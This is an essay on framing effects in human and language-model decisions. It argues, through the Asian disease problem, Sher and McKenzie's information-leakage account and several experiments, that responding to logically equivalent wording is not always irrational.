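# Frames as information: whether language models that respond to wording are irrational

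## Framing effects and the rule that wording should not matter

People often answer the same question differently when its wording changes but the facts do not. Psychologists call a systematic difference of this kind a framing effect, and they call each wording a frame. Researchers in judgment and decision-making have studied framing effects since about 1980, mainly because they look like a failure of rationality, since it is hard to see why a choice should change when the facts have not. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also show framing effects, and several of the researchers who found them have concluded that these too are a failure of rationality.

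### One treatment, two descriptions

Researchers testing a new treatment for a potentially fatal disease could report that 85% of patients who receive it survive at least five years, or that 15% die within five years. Every patient falls into exactly one of these groups, so if either statement is true, the other must be too. Philosophers call such statements logically equivalent.

Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, asked 364 people recruited online to rate how effective a treatment was, using a slider scored from 0 to 10. Each person read one of two descriptions of the same outcome, one worded with "survive" and the other with "die". Those who read "survive" rated the treatment about 2.4 points higher, almost a quarter of the scale.

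Attribute framing describes one attribute of a thing in either positive or negative terms. People usually rate the thing higher when the description is positive. They judge ground beef tastier and less greasy when the label reads "75% lean" than when it reads "25% fat", and they think more of a basketball player who made 40% of his shots than of one who missed 60%. The design is simple, with one object and one number, and no gamble to weigh or second option to compare.

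### The disease problem

In the most famous framing experiment, reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave short questionnaires to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. The students read that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease expected to kill 600 people. They had to choose between two programmes for fighting it, assuming that the scientific estimates of each programme's consequences were exact. One group of 152 chose between programmes A and B, while a second group of 155 read the same story and chose between C and D.

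| Programme | Stated consequence | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| A | "200 people will be saved" | 72% |
| B | 1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 that no one will | 28% |
| C | "400 people will die" | 22% |
| D | 1/3 probability that nobody will die, 2/3 that 600 people will | 78% |

The two versions match, programme by programme. If 200 of the 600 live, then 600 − 200 = 400 die, so A and C have the same result. In B, the lucky third of cases has all 600 saved, which means that nobody dies, and the unlucky two-thirds has no one saved, which means that 600 die. That is D. (Some later critics doubt that the short sentences for A and C really pin down the fate of all 600. The arithmetic takes them at face value, as Tversky and Kahneman did.)

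Within each version, the gamble saves 1/3 × 600 = 200 people on average, the same number as the sure programme saves for certain. Because the averages are equal, a preference for either option reveals an attitude to risk. Most respondents avoided risk when they read about lives saved and took it when they read about lives lost. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

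The share choosing the sure programme fell from 72% under the first wording to 22% under the second. No one answered both versions, but if the two groups were alike, at least half of all respondents would have picked the sure programme under the first wording and the gamble under the second.

Psychologists call this type of experiment risky-choice framing. The experimenter describes a sure option and a gamble either both as gains or both as losses. Its results and those of attribute framing look like the same lapse, but the explanations may differ. In a risky choice, the positive or negative wording applies to both options, so a reader who simply preferred anything described positively would have no reason to favour one over the other.

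Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people actually choose under risk. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) explained in *Choices, Values, and Frames* how the wording sets that point. The wording of Programmes A and B encourages readers to start from a world in which the disease kills all 600, so each survivor is a gain, while the wording of C and D encourages them to start from a world in which no one dies of the disease, so each death is a loss.

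Let v(x) be the subjective value of gaining x lives relative to that starting point (or of losing them, when x is negative), with v(0) = 0. According to the theory, each extra life counts for less the further one gets from the reference point, in either direction. So v(200) is more than a third of v(600), and people prefer the sure rescue to the gamble. Likewise, the certain death of 400 feels more than two-thirds as bad as the death of 600, so people prefer the gamble to the sure loss. Also in the theory, people give moderate and high probabilities less than their full weight, which strengthens both preferences.

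In the 1981 article, "decision frame" meant the chooser's conception of the problem, which the wording only partly controls. Most later work uses "frame" for the wording itself. Sher and McKenzie's encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* distinguishes the two, treating the wording as a public tool for influencing a private frame. "Frame" is best used for the wording, because experimenters control only the wording and can't assume that language models have private frames.

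### Why Tversky and Kahneman thought the rule essential

Prospect theory describes what people do. Whether they are right to do it is a separate question, and the standard answer rests on description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions of a choice should lead to the same decision.

Its force is easiest to see inside expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. On that theory a rational person gives each outcome a utility, weights it by its probability, and takes the option with the highest total. Let u(n) be the utility that someone assigns to the outcome in which n of the 600 people survive. Programmes A and C are both worth u(200). Programmes B and D are both worth (1/3)u(600) + (2/3)u(0). A person who prefers A to B must hold that u(200) is the larger of these two quantities, and a person who prefers D to C must hold that it is the smaller.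 No choice of u makes both true. Expected utility theory has no quarrel with caution about lives, nor with boldness. It cannot accommodate a person who is cautious and bold about the same lottery. (Someone who found the two quantities exactly equal could pick either programme without fault, but exact ties should be rare.)

In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman argued that framing effects are a problem for more than expected utility theory. They ranked four assumptions behind the theory by how strong a claim each has on a rational person. The weakest is cancellation, the rule that a choice should ignore any circumstance in which the options turn out the same. Counter-examples by the economists Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg had already led several theorists to give it up. Next comes transitivity, the rule that whoever prefers X to Y and Y to Z should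 prefer X to Z. They thought one could question this too, for instance if an option's value depends on what one might regret having turned down. They placed invariance at the top, alongside dominance, the rule that one should take an option that is better in some circumstance and no worse in any other.

Theorists had coped with violations of the weaker rules by building theories without them. Tversky and Kahneman held that theorists could not drop invariance in the same way, because the rest of a theory depends on it. A theory that represents options as lists of outcomes and probabilities already treats two descriptions of the same list as one option. For this reason, they wrote, theorists assume invariance tacitly and rarely state it as an axiom. Since a theory must allow framing effects to fit what people do, and they thought a theory of what people should do could never allow them, they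 concluded that a single theory could not both describe how people choose and set the standard for how they should.

Tversky and Kahneman also had evidence that violations can cost money. In one problem, 150 respondents made two decisions side by side. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Following the usual pattern, 73% took the sure gain and the risky loss. Added up, that pair gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better whatever happens. When they showed 86 other respondents the two pairs already added up, everyone took the better one. In a scaled-down version of the original problem, where some respondents played for real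 money, 60% still chose the worse pair.

I find this hard to explain away, but it differs from the disease problem.

The respondents went wrong by treating two decisions separately, not by reacting to a positive or negative description of a single fact. The case shows that some failures of invariance clearly leave people worse off, but not that a person who answers A in one version of the disease problem and D in the other has lost anything.

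In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman were more guarded than their 1986 conclusion suggests. They compared frames to viewpoints in a mountain range. If one peak looks taller from one viewpoint and the other looks taller from another, at least one impression must be wrong, even if a traveller cannot find out which. But they noted that preferences, unlike the heights of mountains, have no objective standard. They added that preference reversals are not necessarily irrational, since looking for every alternative frame takes effort that a sensible person may choose not to make.

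Another defence of the rule is that people accept it on reflection, so framing effects break a standard they hold themselves. Kahneman and Tversky reported that respondents who saw their own conflicting answers were puzzled, and that they still felt the pull of each answer but wished to be consistent. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, object that this claim rested on anecdote. They cite a 1993 study in which Deborah Frisch asked people who had just shown a framing effect on the disease problem whether the two versions should be treated the same. In one experiment 69% said yes, and in another only 47% did.

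McKenzie and colleagues then ran a test with a slightly modified disease problem. Participants answered both versions, saw them side by side, and rated how reasonable it was to respond differently, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 0.4, slightly toward reasonable, and it was 1.3 among those who had shown the framing effect. Reading arguments for and against invariance barely changed these ratings. The experiment is unpublished and includes only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension question, so its exact figures deserve little weight. Together with Frisch's result, it still casts doubt on the idea that nearly everyone endorses invariance once they understand the reason for it.

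The argument from utilities holds whatever respondents want, but only if they have the same beliefs about the programmes whichever version they read. The experiments assume that they do.

### Putting the question to a language model

A language model answers such questions by continuing a text. It computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of mostly human writing, using an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. They then train it on examples of instructions with good answers. People or other models also judge which answers are better, and further training makes similar answers more probable. Because the software usually picks tokens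 partly by chance, experimenters ask the same question many times and count the answers. They can also give one model both versions of a question in separate sessions without it remembering the first, which is not possible with a human respondent.

Researchers had reported framing effects in language models by 2023. In *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, Talboy and Fuller (2023) gave a version of the disease problem to ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard. All three switched programmes when the wording changed from lives saved to deaths, although an updated Bard later answered consistently. Talboy and Fuller treated the switch as a cognitive bias and suggested that models pick up irrational reasoning from the human text in their training data. Those systems are now obsolete, but newer models still show the effect.

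Jeremy M. (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models and Human Decision Makers*, found the usual shift in all six models tested, but its size varied widely, with the largest shift almost three times the smallest. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result may not hold for the newest systems. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), switching between gain and loss wording changed the recommendation in about a third of cases across seven models.

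In the widest comparison, *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models two versions of a voting game in which a voter's survival can depend on how others vote. Some model families reversed their choice almost completely between the versions, while another hardly changed. Each prompt omits some outcomes that the other includes, although Wang and Zhang call the versions logically equivalent. For example, only one version explicitly promises survival to anyone who chooses option A. The models' answers could therefore differ partly because the two prompts gave them different information.

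These experiments all measure frame-sensitivity, the tendency of a person or model to show framing effects. The term is neutral about whether this tendency is rational. That depends on what makes two descriptions "equivalent", which the principle of invariance leaves vague. Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that logical equivalence is not enough, because a speaker's choice of words can itself be informative. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) give two readings of people's preference for ground beef labelled "75% lean". People may be swayed by a pleasant word, or they may infer from the label that ground beef is typically less lean than this and sensibly take that into account. A model could have learned either habit from the human writing in its training data. When its answer changes with the wording, its preferences may therefore be incoherent, or it may have drawn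 a reasonable inference from the words someone chose.

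## Why logically equivalent descriptions can carry different information

When a doctor tells a patient that 85% of people survive a treatment, the patient learns the survival rate and also learns that the doctor said this when he could have said that 15% die. The two statements are logically equivalent, but saying one is not equivalent to saying the other, because the doctor can say either one alone. If doctors tend to talk about survival in some circumstances and death in others, the patient can infer something about the circumstances from the wording.

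In *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (2006), Sher and McKenzie based a general criticism of framing research on this observation. They call two frames information equivalent when a listener can infer nothing relevant to her decision from which one the speaker uses. When she can, the speaker's choice of frame leaks information, whether or not the speaker intends it.

Any statement has endless logical equivalents. As Sher and McKenzie point out, a cup that is 1/4 full is also 3/4 empty, 25% full, and twice as full as a cup that is 1/8 full. What a speaker knows about the cup and how she feels about it affect which description she chooses, sometimes without her noticing, so her choice is evidence about both.

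### The argument in symbols

Let A and B be logically equivalent statements, and let 'A' and 'B', in quotation marks, stand for the speaker's saying them. The speaker must say one or the other. Let C be a condition that matters to the listener's decision and that she is unsure about, for instance that the new treatment saves more patients than the usual one. Now suppose that speakers are more likely to say A when C holds than when it doesn't:

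P('A' | C) > P('A' | not-C)

Here P(X | Y) means the probability of X given Y. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the listener's new odds on C after she hears A:

P(C | 'A') / P(not-C | 'A') = (P(C) / P(not-C)) × (P('A' | C) / P('A' | not-C))

The last fraction is greater than 1, because that is what the supposition amounts to, so hearing A raises the odds of C. Since the speaker must say A or B, the probability of her saying B is 1 minus the probability of her saying A. She is therefore less likely to say B when C holds than when it doesn't, and hearing B lowers the odds. Putting the two results together:

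P(C | 'A') > P(C) > P(C | 'B')

All these probabilities are conditional on A, and therefore B, being true. The listener has the same figures either way, and the gap comes entirely from how speakers choose their words. The gap disappears if she was already certain about C, or if speakers choose their words without regard to C. Sher and McKenzie note that the argument extends to any number of wordings.

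### A worked example with a die

An experimenter can measure both of the probabilities that the argument depends on. In one of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, participants rolled a six-sided die six times and then described the outcome. Those whose die had one black side and five white sides would expect about one black result, while those whose die had five black sides and one white side would expect about five. Sher and McKenzie call an expected, earlier or typical level a reference point. They predicted that speakers would tend to mention the colour that had come up more often than its reference point. They had secretly weighted the dice to get a good spread of outcomes.

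In one case, each colour came up three times in six rolls. Three black results are more than expected from a die with one black side, but fewer than expected from a die with five. When black was the minority colour, 83% of participants said that the die had come up black three times out of six, compared with 36% when black was the majority colour. The others presumably reported the white count.

Now imagine a listener who hears the report but hasn't seen the die. She thinks either die equally likely, and an even split of three and three gives her no reason to change her mind, because by symmetry it is as probable with one die as with the other. It helps to picture 200 speakers who all rolled three black and three white, 100 of them with each die:

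| Die | Reports black count | Reports white count | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black is the minority colour | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Black is the majority colour | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| Total | 119 | 81 | 200 |

Of the 119 speakers who report the black count, 83 have the die with one black side, so after a "black" report the probability that black is the minority colour is 83/119, or about 0.70. After a "white" report it is 17/81, or about 0.21. "Three out of six were black" and "three out of six were white" describe the same rolls, but this listener's probability differs by about 0.49 depending on which report they hear.

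A "black" report multiplies the odds that black is the minority colour by about 2.3, while a "white" report divides them by about 3.8. A listener learns more from "white" because these speakers said it less often overall.

### How a change of belief reverses a choice

Suppose that the patient has to choose between the new treatment, which 85% of patients survive, and a standard treatment whose survival rate she doesn't know. She thinks it is equally likely to be 80% or 90%, and she wants only the best chance of surviving. Suppose also, for illustration, that doctors behave like the people with the dice, and describe the new treatment in terms of survival 83% of the time when it is better than the standard one and 36% of the time when it is worse.

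If the doctor says "85% survive", the patient should assign a probability of 0.70 to the standard treatment being worse than the new one. She then expects 0.70 × 80% + 0.30 × 90% = 83% of patients to survive the standard treatment, which is less than the new treatment's 85%, so she chooses the new one. If he says "15% die", that probability is 0.21. She then expects about 88% to survive the standard treatment, so she refuses the new one. Her values are the same in both cases, and she makes no mistake in either.

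A patient whose choice depends on how her options are worded need not violate expected utility theory if the wording changes the result she expects from one of them. The proof that the usual answers to the disease problem violate the theory assumes that the wording doesn't change beliefs, so it doesn't apply to her.

The reversal also depends on where her threshold lies. In this example, she takes the new treatment if she is more than 50% sure that it is the better one, and 0.50 falls between 0.21 and 0.70. If nasty side effects led her to demand 80% certainty, she would refuse under either wording. A rating on a slider is more sensitive than a choice, because even a small change in belief can shift it.

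### The revised principle

Sher and McKenzie conclude that the traditional form of description invariance, which requires logically equivalent descriptions to lead to identical decisions, "has no standing as a normative principle". They replace it with the principle that information-equivalent descriptions must lead to identical decisions. Under this principle, a framing effect counts against someone's rationality only if the wording gave that person no relevant evidence.

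Sher and McKenzie accept that logically equivalent descriptions support exactly the same conclusions, but not that they should therefore have exactly the same effect on a decision. If A and B are logically equivalent, anyone who knows A can work out B and whatever follows from B, and vice versa. Sher and McKenzie accept this even for conclusions that are only probable, because the step from A to B is certain.

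The argument is about a person who simply knows A, but an experimenter can only tell her A. She then knows that someone said A, and she believes A because she trusts the speaker. She can infer nothing from A that she couldn't infer from B, but she may be able to infer something from the speaker's saying A rather than B. In the die example, "three were black" and "three were white" imply each other, yet people with one black side on their die gave the first report about five times as often as the second, so a listener who used only the literal content would ignore evidence she has.

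Sher and McKenzie's entry *Framing Effects* suggests that researchers overlooked this for so long because they treated a frame as if the experimenter had surgically implanted it in the participant's brain. Logical equivalence is also easier to check, since a researcher can usually judge it by reading the two sentences, whereas testing information equivalence means studying how people choose between them. Sher and McKenzie think the evidence on attribute framing rules out defending logical equivalence as a rough but safe stand-in on the ground that any leaked information is too slight or irrelevant to matter. Differences as large as the one between 83% and 36% also make that defense hard to believe in general.

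### Whether the revision excuses everything

A principle that appeals to information may look too easy to satisfy. For any framing effect, a clever defender could think of some condition C that the wording might have revealed, so no effect would ever count as irrational.

The reply is that imagining a C isn't enough. McKenzie and colleagues require that the conditions that lead speakers to choose a frame also justify how listeners respond to it. Either part of this requirement can fail. If the people with the dice had reported the black count equally often whichever die they held, a listener would have had no reason to treat the reports differently. And if speakers favour the positive wording for treatments that do better than usual, but people rated a treatment lower when they read "85% survive" than when they read "15% die", their response would be unjustified under the leakage account.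 Experimenters can study the speakers separately, so the defence doesn't have to rely on the responses it is meant to justify.

The account also predicts that a wording will have little effect once people are told about C, because they respond to the wording for what it suggests about C. Sher and McKenzie describe a test of this with hypotheses instead of treatments. Participants learned that everyone has genotype A or B and personality type X or Y. Some tested the hypothesis "if a person has personality type Y, then he or she has genotype B". Others tested the logically equivalent hypothesis "if a person has genotype A, then he or she has personality type X". Both groups saw one person with A and X and another with B and Y. When asked which person gave stronger support, most participants picked the one whose traits their own hypothesis mentioned.

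People tend to state hypotheses in terms of rare traits, and a match between two rare traits is stronger evidence than a match between two common ones. This may explain what looks like a framing effect. Someone who suspects that dwarfism causes extra fingers learns more from meeting a person with dwarfism and eleven fingers than from meeting someone with neither. When the hypotheses concerned real conditions and the experimenters reminded participants which ones were rare, the effect almost vanished. Participants then tended to choose the rare combination whether or not the hypothesis mentioned it.

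Sher and McKenzie claim that leaked information justifies the qualitative pattern in attribute framing, meaning that ratings move in a sensible direction. Bayes' rule also determines how far they should move. Given the figures above, a listener who goes from 50% to 70% after a "black" report has responded correctly, and one who goes from 50% to 95% has overreacted. Showing that some response is reasonable therefore does not show that the observed response is the right size. No one can calculate the right size for a patient or a shopper without knowing what that person believed beforehand and how often speakers use each wording.

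Another difficulty is that most framing experiments assign frames at random, so the wording carries no information about the treatment or the beef. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that speakers in ordinary life do not choose their words at random, and that people bring expectations to the laboratory that serve them well outside it. That seems right for a participant who has no idea how the experimenter picked the words. It would not justify the response of someone who knew that a coin toss had picked them and still rated the treatment more highly when it was described in terms of survivors.

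The defence does not cover some of the classic findings. Sher and McKenzie wrote in 2008 that "we do not know" whether important information leaks in risky-choice framing, and McKenzie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, no one had established the double requirement there. A defender would have to explain how wording that applies to both programmes could favour one of them. The revision also does not help Tversky and Kahneman's respondents who chose a pair of bets that was $10 worse whatever happened, because they broke the dominance rule, which does not depend on any view about when two descriptions are equivalent.

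### What people accept on reflection

Kahneman also defended invariance on the grounds that people accept it on reflection, a defence that does not require defining equivalence. He and Tversky left that judgement to the people choosing, partly because critics disputed whether the versions of the disease problem match. In a passage from 2000 that McKenzie and colleagues quote, Kahneman explained that the decision maker should consider both versions and judge whether they differ enough to justify different choices. Someone who judges that they do not, but chooses differently anyway, fails by her own standard. Kahneman was confident that this was true of most people who show framing effects.

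The earliest evidence partly supports him. Frisch (1989), in *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, gave 31 psychology students nine pairs of problems, with the two problems in each pair separated. She then showed them each pair together and asked whether the two situations should be treated the same way or differently. She called a framing effect "true" if people had answered differently but then thought they should not have, and "pseudo" if they stood by the difference. On the disease problem, 65% had answered the two versions differently, but only 10% said the versions should be treated differently. So at most about three of the roughly twenty students who had shown the effect defended it.

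Most of Frisch's other pairs changed the facts as well as the words. In one, a friend offers to fetch a beer from either a fancy hotel or a run-down grocery store, and 60% thought they should treat the two differently when deciding how much to pay. The only other pair that kept the facts fixed was about petrol, priced either at 90 cents a gallon with a 5-cent surcharge for using a card or at 95 cents with a 5-cent discount for cash, and no one thought those should be treated differently. So when only the wording changed, this small group agreed with Kahneman, but the people in Frisch's 1993 experiments were much more divided.

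Asking people about two versions side by side, however, removes the information that a speaker's choice of wording can carry. A patient who hears only "15% die" can wonder why her doctor put it like that. A student looking at both versions knows that an experimenter wrote them both, so neither wording tells her anything about the disease. Even if the student is right to give both versions the same answer, the patient can still be right to take her doctor's wording into account.

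One experiment that McKenzie and colleagues describe avoids this problem. Participants read about a patient deciding whether to have a new treatment, whose doctor could tell her either that it cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. A pie chart showed that the two figures matched. Participants then judged whether letting the doctor's wording influence her would be a mistake or in the patient's best interest. Some first read an argument that only the objective outcome matters. Others read that speakers usually use negative wording when they consider an outcome relatively bad, so the wording may reveal the doctor's attitude. A third group read both arguments, and a fourth read neither. Just over half of all participants thought that the patient should let the wording influence her, and the arguments made no significant difference.

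In another experiment, participants rated how lean ground beef was compared with other beef, once when it was described as "85% lean" and once as "15% fat", and 45% of them gave different ratings. When the experimenters showed the descriptions side by side, said that only the wording differed and invited changes, 15% of participants changed an answer, mostly to make the two match. Participants then rated how reasonable it was to rate the two descriptions differently, on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6. Those who had originally given different ratings averaged 6.4, and the others averaged 3.3. After everyone had read arguments for and against invariance, the first group's average rose slightly, to 6.6, and the second group's rose more, to 4.4.

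All of this work was still in preparation when McKenzie and colleagues described it in 2025, and they warn that the results may depend on how they worded the arguments. In their experiment on the disease problem, the argument against invariance appealed to conflicting values rather than leaked information, so participants' response to it is little evidence for or against Sher and McKenzie's argument.

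The arguments were meant to test a 1974 suggestion by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky that people should accept a truly rational principle more readily the better they understand it. Invariance failed that test here, but the test itself is open to doubt. McKenzie and colleagues concede that researchers who fully understand such principles disagree about them, and they cite work by Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck that studied what people accept in a different way and got rather different results. If about half of people reject a principle and hearing the arguments barely changes their minds, that is good evidence against Kahneman's claim about what people want, but much weaker evidence about whether they are right to want it.

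## What people reveal and infer through the choice of frame

A doctor who says that 85% of patients survive a treatment may have chosen that wording because the treatment saves more people than usual, or because he thinks well of it. Sher and McKenzie's argument applies to any condition that makes one wording more likely than the other. Whether it explains actual framing effects depends on which conditions influence speakers and whether listeners infer them from the wording.

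### Reference points and recommendations

As Sher and McKenzie state the reference-point hypothesis, speakers tend to describe a thing by whichever attribute exceeds its reference point, and listeners tend to infer from the description that it does. Suppose 85% of a doctor's patients survive. If 80% usually do, the doctor has a reason to say "85% survive". If 90% usually do, deaths are up from 10% to 15%, and the doctor has a reason to say "15% die". McKenzie and Nelson, who tested the hypothesis in 2003, noticed that English speakers similarly say a child who has grown is "taller", not "less short".

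According to the implicit-recommendation hypothesis, the wording reveals the speaker's attitude. Speakers tend to use positive wording for things they favour and negative wording for things they don't, and listeners can take the choice of wording as advice.

Sher and McKenzie trace both hypotheses to a looser idea, that speakers mention whatever is most prominent in their minds. An attribute can be prominent because there is an unusual amount of it, because it is dramatic, or because it seems typical of the thing being described. They suspect, for example, that people are more likely to quote a football team's win rate when its wins are thrilling and its defeats dull than when the reverse is true. They admit that this general idea is vague, because no one has a full theory of what makes an attribute prominent.

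A doctor often favours a treatment because it beats the alternatives, so his wording can reveal both a reference point (the usual survival rate) and a recommendation. The patient could look up the survival rate, since it is a fact about the disease. The recommendation reflects the doctor's own attitude, which helps her only if he is well informed and wants what she wants. If she already knows the survival rate of every treatment, she can't learn a reference point from his wording, but she may still learn which treatment he would choose.

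Either hypothesis has to meet McKenzie and colleagues' double requirement. Whatever leads speakers to choose a frame must also justify the listener's response. If doctors said "survive" more often in the morning, their wording would be evidence about the time of day, but the time of day is no reason to accept a treatment.

Even when a frame meets this requirement, people might respond to the wording for an unrelated reason and just happen to move in the direction the evidence supports. Information leakage would then justify the framing effect without explaining it. It explains the effect only if listeners draw the inference and this changes their judgement.

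### Cups of water

McKenzie and Nelson asked people to describe a cup with liquid at the halfway mark. Participants were more likely to call it "half empty" if it had started full than if it had started empty. Other participants, who read only the description, were more likely to infer that the cup had started full if it was described as "half empty". The same pattern appeared with medical treatments. Speakers mentioned deaths more often when the death rate was above its reference point, and readers could infer the reference point from the wording.

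A question about a cup's history may prompt an inference that people would not otherwise make. Sher and McKenzie avoided this by giving each participant a full cup and an empty one. They asked some participants, "just to get things started", to pour water from one to the other and place "a half-full cup" on a marked square, and asked others for "a half-empty cup". After pouring half the water, participants could choose either cup under either wording. They chose the cup that had started full more often when asked for a half-empty one. The result was the same with quarters and three-quarters. Follow-up questionnaires showed that participants had not guessed the experiment's purpose, so they were probably not puzzling over the wording.

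*The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components* (2021) gives figures from a Dutch version by Holleman and Pander Maat. In that version, 84% of the people asked for the "empty" cup chose the one that had been emptied, but only 60% of those asked for the "full" cup chose the one that had been filled.

The difference makes sense, because "full" is the ordinary word for how much a cup holds, and speakers usually need a special reason to say "empty". When McKenzie and Nelson's participants described quarter-full glasses, some of which had just been filled to that level and others emptied to it, 76.5% used "full". Because "empty" is rarer, it is better evidence about the cup's history, just as the less common report was more informative in the die experiment.

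Cups may be an unusually favourable case, since the verbs "fill" and "empty" almost describe how the cup reached its current level. Holleman and Pander Maat also tried 16 written items on other subjects, such as the proportions of healthy and unhealthy fats in supermarket products. Participants read one of the two percentages for a given year and judged whether it had been lower or higher in an earlier year. They thought it had risen in 58% of answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If people infer this little from most wordings, reference points alone may not explain large framing effects. However, participants were judging an earlier year, not what is typical.

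The speaker's half of the hypothesis also has complications. *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components* reports experiments in which participants saw figures for two years, such as the proportions of cats and dogs brought to an animal shelter, and chose which proportion to mention. When asked to describe the change, they mainly chose the animal whose share had grown. When asked to describe the latest year, they tended to choose the animal with the larger share, and growth had no consistent effect.

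If a doctor says "85% survive" only because 85 is the bigger number, the patient learns nothing from his choice of wording, because she already knows which share is larger. She should therefore infer less from a description that names the majority outcome than from one that names the minority, such as "15% die".

Speakers' choice of words also responds to things unrelated to what they are describing. In a Japanese experiment by Honda and colleagues, participants estimated the contents of a nearly empty or nearly full glass from a photograph, then described a half-full glass in an apparently unrelated task. Those who had seen the nearly empty glass were more likely to say "full".

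*Speakers' choice of frame based on reference point* adds that people don't always know why they chose a frame. Many participants cited the water's earlier level as their reason when a story gave it, but almost none mentioned an irrelevant level that had influenced them. The patient's doctor may likewise have said "die" because he had just read about a different disease. His wording can still be evidence about the treatment, but weaker evidence than if only the treatment had affected his choice.

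### A brilliant team and a hopeless one

To study attitudes, Sher and McKenzie asked participants to describe a research and development team at an imaginary technology firm. Half read about a superb team, led by experts who took on very difficult projects and had revolutionary successes. The others read about an utterly incompetent team with the same success rate. Participants then completed three sentences for a supervisor, one of which required them to report either the team's successes or its failures. Those who had read about the superb team were much more likely to report successes.

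This experiment differs from those on reference points because the projects were very hard. A brilliant team should succeed more often than most, but the difficulty of the projects should lower its success rate, so participants had no clear level with which to compare the team's record. They did know whether they were describing an admirable team or a hopeless one.

Leong and colleagues describe a 1989 study by Duchon, Dunegan and Barton that shows how listeners respond to the frame. Participants allocated less money to a team when they read how many of its projects had failed than when they read how many had succeeded. Together, the two studies meet both requirements, because people mention successes more often when describing a good team, and money is better spent on a good team.

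But the teams in the speaker experiment were caricatures. Most people would have a strong opinion of either one, and the experiment doesn't show how much their choice of frame would reveal about a team they mildly liked. The supervisor would also need to trust their opinion.

### Passing on the inference without the frame

None of this shows that inferences cause framing effects. A patient could infer that a treatment is better than usual but rate it highly only because "survive" is a pleasant word. Leong and colleagues tested whether the inferences cause the effect by having one group draw the inferences and another make the ratings.

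In one experiment, 414 undergraduates imagined recruiting for a college basketball team. Each read a description of a high-school player whose performance was called "quite unusual", with either the information that he had made 40% of his shots or that he had missed 60%. A control group rated how valuable he would be on a slider from 0 to 10. A second group read the same descriptions but estimated how often a typical high-school player makes or misses his shots.

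Each member of a third group then read one estimate from the second group, presented as a background fact. If a student in the second group had guessed that typical players make 25% of their shots, the student who received that guess read that typical players make 25% and miss 75%. Everyone in the third group read the same description of the player himself, who had made 40% of his shots and missed 60%. They differed systematically only in which frame the student who supplied their estimate had read.

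| Average answer | From "made 40%" | From "missed 60%" | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group's rating of the player | 4.93 | 3.42 | 0.81 |
| Second group's estimate of shots a typical player makes | 42% | 49% | 0.36 |
| Third group's rating of the player | 5.50 | 4.46 | 0.40 |

The effect size d is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. Readers of "made" thought less of typical players than readers of "missed" did, with 55% of "made" readers putting the typical player below 40%, compared with 28% of "missed" readers. The estimates then strongly affected the ratings. The better the third group thought typical players were, the lower they rated this player, so they showed a "framing effect" without having read different frames.

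The third group's effect was half the size of the ordinary one when measured by d, but about two-thirds of its size in points on the slider (1.04 compared with 1.51). The two measures differ because the third group's ratings varied more, probably because some students received very high estimates and others very low ones. Leong and colleagues found no significant difference between the ordinary effect and the one passed on through estimates, but this doesn't show that the two are equal. The reported statistics imply a 95% range for the difference of roughly −0.6 to 1.6 points, so inferences could account for all of the ordinary effect or only a small part of it.

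The evidence is weakest for the first link, from frame to estimate. The gap of seven percentage points was just statistically significant (p = 0.046) after Leong and colleagues excluded eight students who repeated the player's own 40% as typical, and narrowly missed significance when those students were included (p = 0.065). Students also gave their estimates in the terms they had read, as shots made or shots missed, so a general habit of guessing low numbers would create a gap in the same direction.

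The second group also made an estimate because the experimenters asked for one, while someone who is only rating the player may never wonder what is typical. The experiment therefore shows that such an inference is enough to produce a framing effect, but not how often people make one unprompted.

### What experts already know

If people use wording to fill gaps in their knowledge, it should influence them less when they have no gap to fill. Leong and colleagues tested this in their second experiment, in which the 364 people who rated a medical treatment also rated a basketball player who had either made 60% of his free throws or missed 40%. They had recruited 198 of these people through an advertisement for fans of the NBA, the North American professional basketball league. Free throws are unopposed shots from a fixed line, so players' records are easy to compare. A 60% record is poor by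 NBA standards, since only six of 122 players listed for the 2015–16 season did worse.

After giving both ratings, participants took a six-question basketball quiz with ten seconds for each answer. Leong and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the framing effect to quiz scores. For the basketball player, the predicted gap between frames fell from 2.27 points among people with no correct answers to 0.56 among those with six. For the medical treatment, it barely changed, from 2.46 to 2.38. So people who knew more about basketball were not harder to influence in general.

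The evidence is less consistent than these figures imply on their own. An unplanned analysis found the predicted pattern only among women, because men showed no framing effect for the basketball player whatever their quiz score. Leong and colleagues reply that knowledge can reduce an effect only in a group that shows one. That is fair, but the support still comes from only part of the sample. Their first experiment found no influence of self-rated basketball knowledge, though only 9% of those students called themselves very knowledgeable.

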